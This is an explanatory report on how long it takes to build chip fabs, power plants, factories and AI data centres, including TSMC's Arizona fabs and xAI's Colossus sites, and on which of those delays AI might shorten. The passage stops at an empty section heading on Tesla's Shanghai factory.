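# How long it takes to build chip fabs, power plants, transmission lines and large factories, and which delays AI could remove

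## What is a lead time, and what decides when a project finishes?

A lead time is the time between a stated starting event, such as an order, a permit application or groundbreaking, and a stated finishing event, such as delivery, first output or full output. It is usually years for the large facilities covered here, which are semiconductor fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers), power plants, transmission lines, data centres and other big factories. Lead times vary widely even among energy projects. Gorgian's *Delivering the Energy Transition*, a brief from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, gives two to three years for battery storage and over ten years for a large light-water reactor, the most common type of nuclear plant.

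These waits matter for forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change the physical economy, because more computing requires more fabs and data centres, which require more power plants and transmission lines. If AI systems did the planning and robots did much of the building, only some of the waiting would disappear. Working out which waits would remain requires knowing what a project is waiting for at each point, and published durations are less useful for this than they seem.

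### From a site to full output

The owner of a project first picks a location, checks that the scheme is viable, secures rights to land and water, and takes the design from a concept to detailed drawings. Public agencies then review the project's effects on its surroundings before issuing permits. Financing continues until the final investment decision, when the owner commits the money for full construction. The owner also has to order long-lead equipment, which takes so long to arrive that buyers order it years ahead. Examples include gas turbines, large transformers, and the lithography machines that print circuits on wafers.

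Civil works follow, in which builders clear the ground, pour foundations and put up structures. During installation, crews put the machines in place. In a fab, this begins with tool move-in, when the first production machines enter the cleanroom. Commissioning is the testing and adjusting that makes the plant fit to operate. After first output, the operator raises the volume and the share of good products to the planned level, a stage called the ramp.

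Power plants also need a grid connection. Interconnection means the studies, agreements and construction needed to connect a plant, or a large user of electricity, to the grid.

In real projects, these stages overlap. Gorgian's diagram of a typical project shows permitting, financing, contracting, procurement and interconnection all happening alongside design, before construction. EPRI (2024) used the phrase "messy middle" in a chart of the same activities. One complication is that the parties wait for each other. The American Public Power Association noted in a July 2026 summary of grid data that a generating project needs landowners, permit authorities, power purchasers, equipment suppliers and financiers to agree. A financier may well want the power purchaser to sign first.

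### Where the clock starts and stops

Semiconductor Digest reported that Exyte, an engineering firm that has worked on close to 300 fabs, gives 38 months for a US fab, from permitting and design to the start of wafer production. In the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, construction starts in month 14 and lasts 24 months. The owner could therefore correctly say 38 months and the builder 24 for the same fab. The finish date also depends on which milestone is used. The fab database of the trade association SEMI has separate start dates for equipment, first silicon and production.

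Some lead times are published without a starting or finishing event. For example, *Speed to Deploy*, a page from the US solar industry's trade association, SEIA, gives 1.44 years as the average development timeline for a solar plant. The page argues that solar and storage are the fastest sources to build. Gorgian's range for solar is three to six years, with two to four for development and one to two for construction and commissioning. SEIA's figure falls within the range for construction and commissioning, so it probably covers little else.

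The same problem appears in grid data. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) collected records from 56 US grid operators and utilities. For plants that began operating in 2024, the median time to operation was 55 months from the request for a grid connection and 35 months from the signed interconnection agreement. These medians come from different sets of plants, so the 20-month difference does not measure how long the grid studies took. Only seven grid operators and utilities supplied usable agreement dates, while Texas, where connections are relatively quick, dominated the 2024 sample for the 55-month figure. Where the time from request to agreement can be measured directly, the median was well over three years in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of the next edition.

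Permitting figures have all of these problems. The number quoted most often in US debates is 4.5 years, the average time federal agencies took to complete an environmental impact statement. This is the most detailed review that federal environmental law requires before an agency approves or funds a project. The figure comes from *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020), by the White House Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ). The median in the same data was 3.5 years. A few very slow reviews, including one of 21 years and one of 25, raised the average.

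Five years later, CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) changed the end point from the agency's final decision to the publication of the final statement. The reported time for 2021–2024 could therefore be a mean of 3.8 years to the decision, a median of 2.5 years to the decision, or a median of 2.4 years to the statement. The start point can also shift. Timing begins when an agency publishes a notice of intent, and some agencies do substantial preparatory work first, so an agency could improve its record just by giving notice later.

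The counted time also includes pauses. CEQ did not subtract them, whether they were caused by the agency, the applicant, Congress or a loss of funding, because agencies don't consistently announce them. Construction records include pauses too. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) notes that most of the reactors under construction for more than ten years have had their construction suspended at times. Only one, an Indian prototype, has been under continuous construction for more than ten years.

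An average time to completion covers only the projects that finish. Of the generating capacity that applied for a US grid connection between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%, the American Public Power Association reports. Many of the withdrawn requests may never have been serious, and Rand and colleagues suggest that recent reforms pushed out some of the older and less viable ones, so 75% is not the failure rate of good projects. But a developer who reads "55 months" as a forecast assumes their project will join a small and probably favoured group. In one batch of applications at PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, there were 306 projects in the first phase of study, 216 in the second and 130 in the third, with some withdrawing along the way, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing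 Time and Metrics* (2026). The third-phase system study took 152 days on average, but that average covers only those 130 projects.

Averages over finished projects also reflect past conditions, so they are a weak guide to how long an application filed today will take. Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks these queues, found a median wait of 5.9 years for plants that began operating in 2025, up from 5.1 the year before. Those plants applied around 2019 or 2020, before the current reforms. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reported 4.8 years for plants finished in the first half of 2026.

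As a remedy, CEQ suggests survival analysis, a statistical method that includes unfinished cases. Suppose ten projects apply in the same year, two finish after three years, and the other eight are still waiting after six. Averaging only the finished projects gives three years. Survival analysis also counts the other eight as having waited at least six years, so the median is above six. Hardly any commonly quoted lead times are calculated this way.

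### The critical path

A project's finishing date depends on which tasks have to wait for others, as well as on how long each stage takes. The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and it sets the earliest possible completion date, according to *Ten Best Practices*, a scheduling guide for federal auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

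Take an invented plant with five tasks:

- Permits take 12 months.
- Foundations take 10 months and cannot start without the permits.
- The main equipment takes 30 months to arrive, and the owner orders it on day one.
- Installation takes 8 months and needs both the foundations and the equipment.
- Commissioning takes 4 months and comes last.

Thirty months is a realistic delivery time for a large transformer. Participants in Norton Rose Fulbright's discussion *The Shift Back to Gas* quoted times ranging from 18 to 48 months.

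Two chains run through this plan. Permits, foundations, installation and commissioning add up to 12 + 10 + 8 + 4 = 34 months. Delivery, installation and commissioning add up to 30 + 8 + 4 = 42. The plant takes 42 months, because installation cannot begin until the slower of the two preparations is done:

finish = max(permits + foundations, delivery) + installation + commissioning

The foundations are ready in month 22, then sit unused for eight months. Schedulers call those eight months float, which is how late a task can run without delaying the project.

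| Change to the plan | Permit chain (months) | Equipment chain (months) | Plant finishes (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 42 | 42 |
| No permit needed | 22 | 42 | 42 |
| Delivery 10 months faster | 34 | 32 | 34 |
| Both | 22 | 32 | 32 |

Abolishing the permit alone saves no time, because the foundations just wait longer for the delivery. Cutting ten months from delivery saves only eight, because after eight the permit chain becomes the critical path. Making both changes saves the other two months as well, and the plant finishes in month 32. A month cut from installation or commissioning saves a full month in every row, because both tasks lie on both chains.

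GAO's *Critical Path Management* tells managers to recalculate the critical path after each progress update, because delays and early finishes change which tasks are on it, and to monitor tasks that are nearly critical. The bottleneck for a whole industry can change too. Transformers may be the bottleneck this year, but shortening their lead times would help only until something else became the bottleneck.

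### Four sources of delay

Most of the time in a large project goes to physical work, equipment supply, permitting and financing. Physical work covers site preparation, civil works, installation, commissioning and the ramp-up to full production. Equipment supply is the wait for machines, including queue time, when the supplier is filling earlier orders and nobody is working on the buyer's machine. Permitting is the time spent getting official consent. Financing is the time spent raising money, or waiting until demand is certain enough to commit it.

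The boundaries are rough. Interconnection falls under several headings because its studies resemble permitting, while its grid upgrades involve both equipment and construction. Exyte's breakdown for fabs combines permits and design, so it can't show how much permit reform would affect the time before construction.

A project's total time can't be split into percentages for permits, equipment and physical work, because these overlap. In the invented plant, physical work takes 22 months, equipment 30 and permitting 12, which adds up to 64 months in a project that lasts 42.

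One could instead calculate how much sooner the plant would finish if only one source were removed. Instant physical work would cut the total from 42 months to 30, saving 12, and instant delivery would cut it to 34, saving 8. Removing the permit would save nothing. These savings add up to only 20 months, and the owner can save the other 22 only by removing more than one source at a time. Stages overlap in real schedules too. For a US fab, Exyte allows 14 to 20 months for permits and design and 24 for construction. These could add up to 44 months, but the total is 38 because construction starts in month 14 whether or not the paperwork and drawings are complete.

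Financing makes the division even harder because it often determines the order of events. Suppose the owner's bank will not pay for the equipment until the permits are in hand. The order then goes out in month 12, the longest chain is 12 + 30 + 8 + 4, and the plant takes 54 months. Without the bank's condition, the permit would still take 12 months but would not delay the project. Abolishing the permit would save a year, and so would a bank willing to pay on day one, but doing both would still save only one year. The 12 months therefore cannot be assigned to permitting or financing alone.

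Field data rarely allow this kind of test. Solar plants built in California since 2018 typically took over four years to start operating after signing their grid agreements. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to causes outside the interconnection process, including the search for buyers, permitting and unfinished transmission lines, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. That would require knowing which tasks held up which others at each plant.

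### Finishing one project sooner, or building more of them

So far this section has covered when one plant finishes. How many plants a country can build is a separate question, and either can change without the other.

In a steady state, the number of plants under construction equals the number started each year multiplied by the years each one takes to build. A country that starts ten plants a year, each taking 42 months, has 35 under construction. If the lead time falls to 21 months, completions rise temporarily and then return to ten a year, with about 18 plants under construction. The annual number of completions rises permanently only if owners use the freed crews and cranes to start more plants. They may well do so where labour was the limit, but where the limit was money, land or the number of customers, faster building does not increase how many plants are finished each year.

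In the 2010s, China built fabs faster than the United States, but the difference in speed was much smaller than the difference in number. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) used a database of finished projects and counted only from the start of construction. It found that China built 95 new fabs between 2010 and 2020, in an average of 675 days each, while the United States built 22, in an average of 918 days. Matching China's pace would have finished each American fab eight months sooner on average, but it would not have produced another 73 fabs. China itself was slower in the previous decade, averaging 747 days, and still finished 75 fabs.

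The goal of tripling world nuclear capacity by 2050 depends almost entirely on how many reactors builders start. The World Nuclear Association calculates that by the mid-2030s, they would have to start about six times as many a year as they do now. They started eleven in 2025. Shorter construction would help, but builders would still need sites, crews and heavy components for more than sixty reactors a year.

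In its scheduling guide, GAO asks planners to check that labour, materials and equipment will be available when needed for each task. A single project can often secure them by outbidding other projects. A buyer who pays a turbine maker for an earlier place in the production schedule gets a power plant sooner. But if the maker's factory was already at full capacity, it ships the same number of turbines that year, and another buyer's plant is finished later.

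## How long does it take to build a chip fab, and where do the months go?

VerWey estimates that a new fab typically takes two to four years to build. Putting up the building can be the quicker part. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, finished the building of its first Arizona fab in a little over a year, then needed more than two years to install the machines and start volume production.

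### From bare ground to first wafers

The owner first needs a plot, which may cover hundreds of acres, with enough water and power. VerWey cites estimates that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and says a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Slight vibrations blur the patterns that lithography machines print, so builders keep away from highways and railways and often stand the fab on piles, which are columns of concrete or steel that reach down to firm ground. Earthquakes are also a problem, although Japan and Taiwan have built many fabs despite them.

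The shell (the frame, floors, walls and roof) goes on top of the piles. A typical large fab takes 83,000 tons of reinforcing steel and 785,000 cubic yards of concrete, according to Exyte figures reported in Semiconductor Digest. The facility accounts for only $4–6 billion of a total cost above $20 billion, and most of the rest goes to machines.

Inside the shell, contractors build the cleanroom, a hall with filtered, almost dust-free air and constant temperature and humidity. A typical Exyte cleanroom covers 40,000 square metres. Other crews install the utilities, which supply the machines with power, very pure water, gases and chemicals, and carry away waste and exhaust. Setting up a cleanroom typically takes about a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Postpones Mass Production at Arizona Fab to 2025*.

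The next stage is tool move-in, when crews install the production machines, which the industry calls tools. A fab of this size holds about 2,000 tools, and each needs around 50 connections to pipes, ducts and cables, so crews have about 100,000 connections to fit and test. A single extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the type that prints the finest patterns, arrives in 40 freight containers.

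After connecting a tool, engineers adjust it and run test wafers until the results meet the specification. The next stage is process qualification, in which they send wafers through the whole sequence of steps and check that enough of the finished chips work and that they keep working. The fab then makes its first wafers for sale and begins to increase production.

Many of these jobs can overlap. One crew can build the water plant while another raises the shell. The owner orders tools long before the fab floor is built, and operators can train at an existing fab. Large fabs also open in parts, so crews can connect tools in a finished bay while builders work on the next one behind a partition.

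The order of work at any one spot is much harder to change. Workers can't unpack a tool until the air is clean, or test it until it is connected. The fab can't finish a wafer until it has at least one working tool of every necessary type. A late lithography machine therefore delays the first chip if it is the fab's only one, but if it is the tenth, it only slows the increase in output.

### How fast different countries build

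The 635 fabs in VerWey's data, all built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, took an average of 682 days, or about 22 months, from the start of construction to production. The first two columns of figures below come from those data, and the last two from schedules that Exyte presented in 2025. Exyte's construction times of 13, 16 and 24 months have been converted to days.

| Region | All new-site fabs (days) | Fabs making 100,000 or more wafers a month (days) | Exyte, construction only (days) | Exyte, from permitting and design (months) |
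|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 | 666 | – | – |
| South Korea | 620 | 664 | – | – |
| Taiwan | 654 | 731 | about 395 | 19 |
| Europe (first column includes the Middle East) | 690 | – | about 730 | 34 |
| China | 701 | 655 | – | – |
| Americas (Exyte: US only) | 736 | none in the US | about 730 | 38 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 | 720 | about 485 | 23 |

American fabs took an average of 918 days to build in the 2010s, up from 665 in the 1990s. The slowdown is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The country built only 22 fabs in the 2010s, compared with 55 in the 1990s, so a couple of troubled projects can move the later average a lot. If two of the 22 had taken five years each, the other 20 would have averaged 827 days. The data also leave out expansions of existing fabs, which is how firms such as Samsung and TSMC often add capacity.

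Like other averages of finished projects, these leave out the slowest recent ones. The sample includes only fabs in production by December 2020, so it makes construction times in the 2010s look shorter than they were, especially in countries that started many fabs late in the decade.

VerWey's comparison between decades doesn't adjust for fab size either. Wafer output alone is unlikely to explain the American slowdown, because the United States built no fab in the largest class during the period. The largest fabs took longer to build than the regional average in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but less time in China and Southeast Asia.

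But fabs with the same output can take very different amounts of work to build. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said that 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity cost substantially more to build for the company's 2-nanometre process than for its older 3-nanometre one. An American fab of the 2010s may therefore have needed more equipment than one of the 1990s with the same output.

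Exyte puts the United States 19 months behind Taiwan, while the 30-year averages in VerWey's data are only 82 days apart. Exyte's gap is larger partly because it includes permitting and design, where the United States loses eight months, and partly because the 30-year averages include decades when American builders were faster. In the 2010s, when Taiwanese fabs averaged 642 days, the gap in VerWey's data was about nine months. Exyte's gap for the work after permitting and design is eleven months, so the two sources roughly agree about recent construction.

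VerWey and Exyte disagree more about how long construction takes. Exyte's construction times are six months shorter than VerWey's 2010s averages for the United States and eight months shorter for Taiwan. Exyte stops counting when a fab can start wafers, and the production dates in VerWey's database may come later. Exyte's figures are also a builder's typical schedule, which may leave out projects that went badly. Southeast Asia is harder to reconcile, since it is the slowest region in the 30-year data but the second fastest in Exyte's table. Its builders may have improved.

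### Permits or experience?

Tom's Hardware attributes the American lag to slow permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction. According to Semiconductor Digest, Herbert Blaschitz, the Exyte executive who presented the figures, stressed experience instead. He said Taiwanese builders have very good suppliers and do this work every day, so their drawings can leave out half the detail in Western ones.

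Permits appear to be the smaller problem in Exyte's figures. Of the 19-month gap between the United States and Taiwan, eight months come before construction and eleven during it. An American project would take 30 months (6 + 24) with Taiwanese permitting and design times, or 27 months (14 + 13) with Taiwanese construction times. The eight months also include design, which goes faster when the drawings need less detail. Permits could still cause some of the delay after groundbreaking, since Exyte has American permitting and design running to as late as month 20.

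VerWey argues that permitting rules are part of the reason American fabs take so long to build. That may well be true, but the 253-day increase in the American average between the 1990s and the 2010s is weak evidence for it. The average is measured from the start of construction, so it includes any delays from permits needed during construction but not the wait for permission to begin.

If most of the delay comes from crews and suppliers who rarely build fabs, an AI system that gave every site the knowledge of an experienced Taiwanese contractor might save more time than permit reform would.

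### TSMC's five fabs in Arizona

The individual fabs at TSMC's Phoenix campus illustrate these stages. TSMC chose the site in 2020 and began building in spring 2021.

| Fab | Construction began | Building finished | First tools | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2021 | mid-2022 | December 2022 | fourth quarter of 2024 |
| 2 | by December 2022 | 2025 | due fourth quarter of 2026 | planned for second half of 2027 |
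| 3 | April 2025 | – | due September 2027 | planned by the end of the decade |
| 4 | by April 2026 | – | – | no date announced |
| 5 | December 2026 | – | – | no date announced |

Fab 1's building took about 14 months to construct, according to the dates in AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*. The first tools arrived about six months later, in December 2022 (TSMC, 2022). High-volume production began 22 to 24 months after that, so more than half of the three and a half years came after the first tools arrived.

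A shortage of skilled workers accounted for some of that time. In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that Arizona had too few workers with the expertise to install equipment in a fab, and that the company was sending technicians from Taiwan to train them. The shortage fits Blaschitz's explanation better than the one about permits. *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers* (Gordon, 2023) reported that production would probably slip to 2025. TSMC later dated the start of high-volume production to late 2024, within the year it had originally planned. The City of Phoenix describes the fab's yields, the share of chips that work, as comparable to those in Taiwan.

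Fab 2 has been slower overall. TSMC announced in December 2022 that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026. It later delayed production to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). If TSMC meets that date, fab 2 will have taken at least 55 months, about a year longer than fab 1.

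Construction problems probably don't explain the extra year. Contractors finished the structure in 2025, but the first tools were not due until the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Fitting out would account for part of that gap, since fab 1 needed about six months between the finished building and the first tools. TSMC may also have chosen to wait, because its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the Arizona schedule depends mostly on the market and on customers' demand.

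The plan for fab 2 allows 7 to 14 months from tool move-in to volume production, compared with 22 to 24 months at fab 1. This faster schedule is still only a target. Trained local crews could explain the difference. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that experience in Arizona had made the company much more confident of good progress there.

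The permit seems to have delayed the start of construction on fab 3. TSMC broke ground in late April 2025 (Evertiq, 2025), only hours after receiving the permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. The schedule allows about 29 months from groundbreaking to the first tools, compared with 20 at fab 1.

TSMC was still applying for permits for fab 4 in January 2026. By late April it had started early construction, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). It broke ground on fab 5 on 4 December, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

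It is too early to say that TSMC builds faster in Arizona with practice, because only fab 1 has reached volume production. The company is starting fabs more often, though. It began two in the first four years and three in the next twenty months.

### Why the ramp takes a year or more

A fab that has started production may still be far from its planned output. Some tools will not have arrived, and two tools of the same model rarely behave identically, so engineers have to adjust each new one until its wafers match those from the other tools. They also have to raise the yield.

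Yield starts low because making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps, and small failure rates compound. If each of 1,000 steps leaves a chip intact 99.9% of the time, and failures are independent, the yield is about 37%. Raising the success rate to 99.99% per step lifts the yield to about 90%. Real defects don't follow this simple model exactly, but compounding is why engineers spend so long hunting for faults that affect one chip in a thousand.

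Experiments on the production line are slow because a wafer takes months to pass through it. An engineer who changes an early step may not see the effect on finished chips until the following quarter. Tests on partly finished wafers answer some questions earlier, and engineers can try many changes at once on different wafers. But when one change depends on the result of another, extra staff or better analysis won't make the wafers arrive sooner. AI could reduce the number of rounds needed by choosing better experiments.

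Customers add another wait because, as GeekRadar notes, they have to qualify their own designs on a new line before they rely on it. They can't finish until the line makes samples.

TSMC's newest process shows how slowly a production ramp can begin. The company says its 2-nanometre process entered high-volume production at two sites in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025, with good yield. In the first quarter of 2026, the revenue shares TSMC reported for its 3-, 5- and 7-nanometre processes accounted for the entire advanced-chip share, leaving no measurable share for 2-nanometre chips. In the second quarter, 2-nanometre chips brought in 3% of wafer revenue, according to TSMC.

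TSMC makes wafers well before customers pay for them, so revenue understates how many are in production. Its inventory rose from 74 days to 87 over those two quarters, largely because of the 2-nanometre ramp. Still, half a year after high-volume production officially began, the process was a small part of TSMC's business.

This ramp was also harder than at most new fabs because both the process and the buildings were new. TSMC starts its newest processes in Taiwan, where the fabs can work closely with its researchers, and sends them abroad later. Fab 2 in Arizona will use the 3-nanometre process, which TSMC has run in Taiwan since 2022. Its engineers will know many of the faults to look for, but they will still have to get the new tools to match the ones in Taiwan.

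### Can a newcomer do it in under three years?

In April 2026 an analyst asked Wei about Terafab, a chipmaking project that Elon Musk had recently announced. Wei replied that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production, with "no shortcuts". That makes three to five years in total. Wei had a commercial reason to say so, because customers who expect a rival to open soon have less reason to commit to TSMC. But in 2023, before Terafab existed, a TSMC spokesperson gave a similar figure for construction, saying that an advanced fab on the scale of the first Arizona one typically takes two and a half to three years to build, according to EMSNow's *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*.

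A fab can be built in less than two years. The 635 fabs in VerWey's data took slightly less than that on average to start production, and the Japanese ones averaged 19 months. Even fabs in the largest size class averaged less than two years in some countries. China built 32 of them in an average of 655 days, and Japan and South Korea each built seven in an average of about 665 days. Blaschitz described a very large fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months, apparently including permits and design.

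Location seems to have mattered more than ownership in these cases. Foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of China's large advanced fabs, and the 20-month fab in Taiwan belongs to an American company that Blaschitz declined to name. Foreign owners built quickly in places that already had experienced builders and suppliers.

Recent plans for fabs that will make the most advanced chips are no faster than Wei's range. TSMC had begun building its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, by January 2026, and plans to start volume production there in 2028. The company wants capacity sooner than new fabs can provide it, so it is also converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips. This avoids the need for a new building but reduces 5-nanometre output.

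Wei's figure is more plausible as an estimate of the time to full output. Even a fab that opened after 20 months would take 32 months to reach its planned volume if the ramp took a year, so getting there in under three years would be possible but would leave little room for delays. Fab 1 in Arizona took three and a half years just to begin high-volume production.

Terafab would prove Wei wrong if it reached its planned volume by the end of 2028. Musk announced it only shortly before Wei's remarks, so that would take less than three years. Merely starting production in 2028 would fit Wei's range, which allows a fab to open after two years. Terafab also needs a manufacturing process. TSMC now allows five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity for it and ramp it up, so a newcomer in a hurry would have to obtain a process that another company has already developed and then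 make it work on its own tools.

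## How have some factories and data centres been built in months?

A large car or battery factory typically takes two to three years from groundbreaking to first output. Hyundai began production at its electric-car plant in Georgia in October 2024, two years after breaking ground. Panasonic broke ground on a battery plant in Kansas in November 2022 and began mass production 32 months later, in July 2025. By contrast, Tesla's Shanghai factory was making cars nine months after construction began, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a large data centre running in about four months.

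Both of those times are real, but they leave out what was in place before the measured period began. The xAI time also leaves out a lot of work that came later.

### How long a large AI data centre usually takes

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks the biggest AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures construction time from the first visible land clearing or construction. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes a building begins operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power is missing.

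From land clearing, a site takes a median of two to two and a half years to reach one gigawatt (GW) of power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly what a million American homes use. Epoch calls this base rate unproven, since few sites have got that far. The first buildings on a campus open much sooner:

| Site | First site work | First computing (months later) | 1 GW of total power (months after first site work) |
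|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (xAI) | April 2024 | August 2024 (4) | – |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 (8) | by June 2026 (16) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | June 2025 (16) | by March 2026 (25) |
| Abilene, Texas (Crusoe, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | September 2025 (16) | about November 2026 (29) |

The gigawatt dates assume that a site's total power is 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, the typical ratio in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Two less exceptional sites in Epoch's records took 21 and 27 months to start computing. Meta began clearing land for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024, and Epoch AI doesn't expect the first phase to start running until January 2028.

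Many projects are also behind schedule. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that up to half of the data centre capacity planned for the year could be late.

Counting from a later start date can make an ordinary project look very fast. Amazon began construction at New Carlisle in September 2024 and had seven buildings running within seven months, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). But Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and the opening of those buildings to June 2025, 16 months later. Amazon started looking for a site in late 2022, about two and a half years before that opening, according to WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject*.

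### Colossus 1

xAI says it built the first Colossus system in 122 days and doubled it in another 92, Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports. The satellite record roughly agrees. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work begins with a new road on 24 April 2024, and 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, are in place by 2 September, 131 days later.

xAI put its Memphis data centre in an empty Electrolux appliance factory, so it didn't have to lay foundations or put up a shell. City officials agreed to the project with what Fortune (2024) called "extreme haste", although the local utility expected it to need up to 150 MW of power and a million gallons of cooling water a day.

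The utilities' timelines suggested that a full power supply would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. xAI brought in mobile gas generators instead. It also built two substations itself, at $24 million each. *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that this work took 97 days, compared with the utility's usual 12 to 18 months. The site began drawing 150 MW from the grid through a new substation on 1 May 2025, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). This was a year after work began.

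Shelby County did not issue a permit until July 2025, after months of dispute with environmental groups, and the permit covered 15 gas turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway*. Aerial photographs showed 35 on the site at the peak.

xAI also had to redo the cooling. In autumn 2025 it was replacing the original air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and Epoch estimates that the site lost about a quarter of its computing capacity for up to two months. The last chillers were out of use by February 2026, 22 months after work began. For a company racing to train a model, losing some capacity in the second year was probably a good price for having the whole cluster in the first.

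### Colossus 2

For its second Memphis cluster, xAI again started with an existing building, of about a million square feet. It bought a former Duke Energy power plant just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, as the site for its power supply. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines on trailers would need no air permit if each stayed for less than 12 months, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). By May 2026 Cleanview had counted 59 turbines in satellite images, with a capacity of about 1.3 GW, and the data centre had no utility power.

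Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that Colossus 2 had reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 months for rival clusters, and could reach a gigawatt three months later. However, images described in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* showed that at six months the site had enough cooling for 200 MW but its turbines were not fully connected. Computing began in October, after nearly eight months. The site took between 13 and 16 months to reach a gigawatt, rather than nine, but this was still much faster than at New Carlisle or Abilene. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 was the largest known AI data centre by late November 2026, with 1,246 MW of computing equipment.

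The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 for running the turbines without permits. It estimated that the 27 turbines it knew of could release about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. The alleged figure has since risen to over 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. The court has not yet decided on penalties, which can reach $124,426 a day for each violation.

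Even large penalties might not change the decision to build this way. Cleanview, citing a filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reports that Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites. If the court treated 27 turbines as 27 violations and imposed the maximum penalty every day for a year, the total would be about $1.2 billion, or roughly one month of Anthropic's payments. The mobile turbines SpaceX has agreed to buy would cost about $2 billion, less than two months of those payments. An order to switch the turbines off would hurt far more than a fine, because xAI says its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

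### Fast buildings that still had to wait

Crusoe, OpenAI's building partner in Abilene, started on bare land. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, thousands of people worked around the clock, and Crusoe announced that the first two buildings were operational 12 months after they started going up. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the time from land clearing at 16 months for the first building and 19 for the second.

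Texas approved the permit for a 360 MW gas plant six days after Crusoe applied. The site also had a substation from 2022 big enough to supply the first two buildings, so they may not have had to wait for the gas plant.

The next two buildings were slower. Crusoe planned to finish them in 12 months, but Cleanview reported that they were still not online after 15. Epoch estimates that they opened slightly earlier. During the first winter, faults in power and cooling equipment took the campus offline for days at a time. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. A typical data centre without its own power plant costs $9–11 billion per gigawatt.

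Amazon's New Carlisle data centre reached a gigawatt on grid power about eight months before Abilene did, although Amazon had started clearing land less than four months before Crusoe. Crusoe had never built a large data centre before Abilene, so its choice of power supply may not explain the whole difference. But a private power plant doesn't guarantee an earlier finish.

Meta saved time at its Prometheus campus in Ohio by using weatherproof tents instead of conventional buildings. The first five conventional buildings took two to three years, whereas the tents were running in a few months, according to Gadget Review's *Meta's AI Tent Cities Reveal the Desperate State of the Compute Wars*. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that the tents have no backup diesel generators. At the end of August 2026, some apparently complete tents were still waiting to be connected to their power plants,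 according to Epoch AI. Power was on the critical path by then, so putting up the tents faster would not have got them running any sooner.

### Tesla in Shanghai

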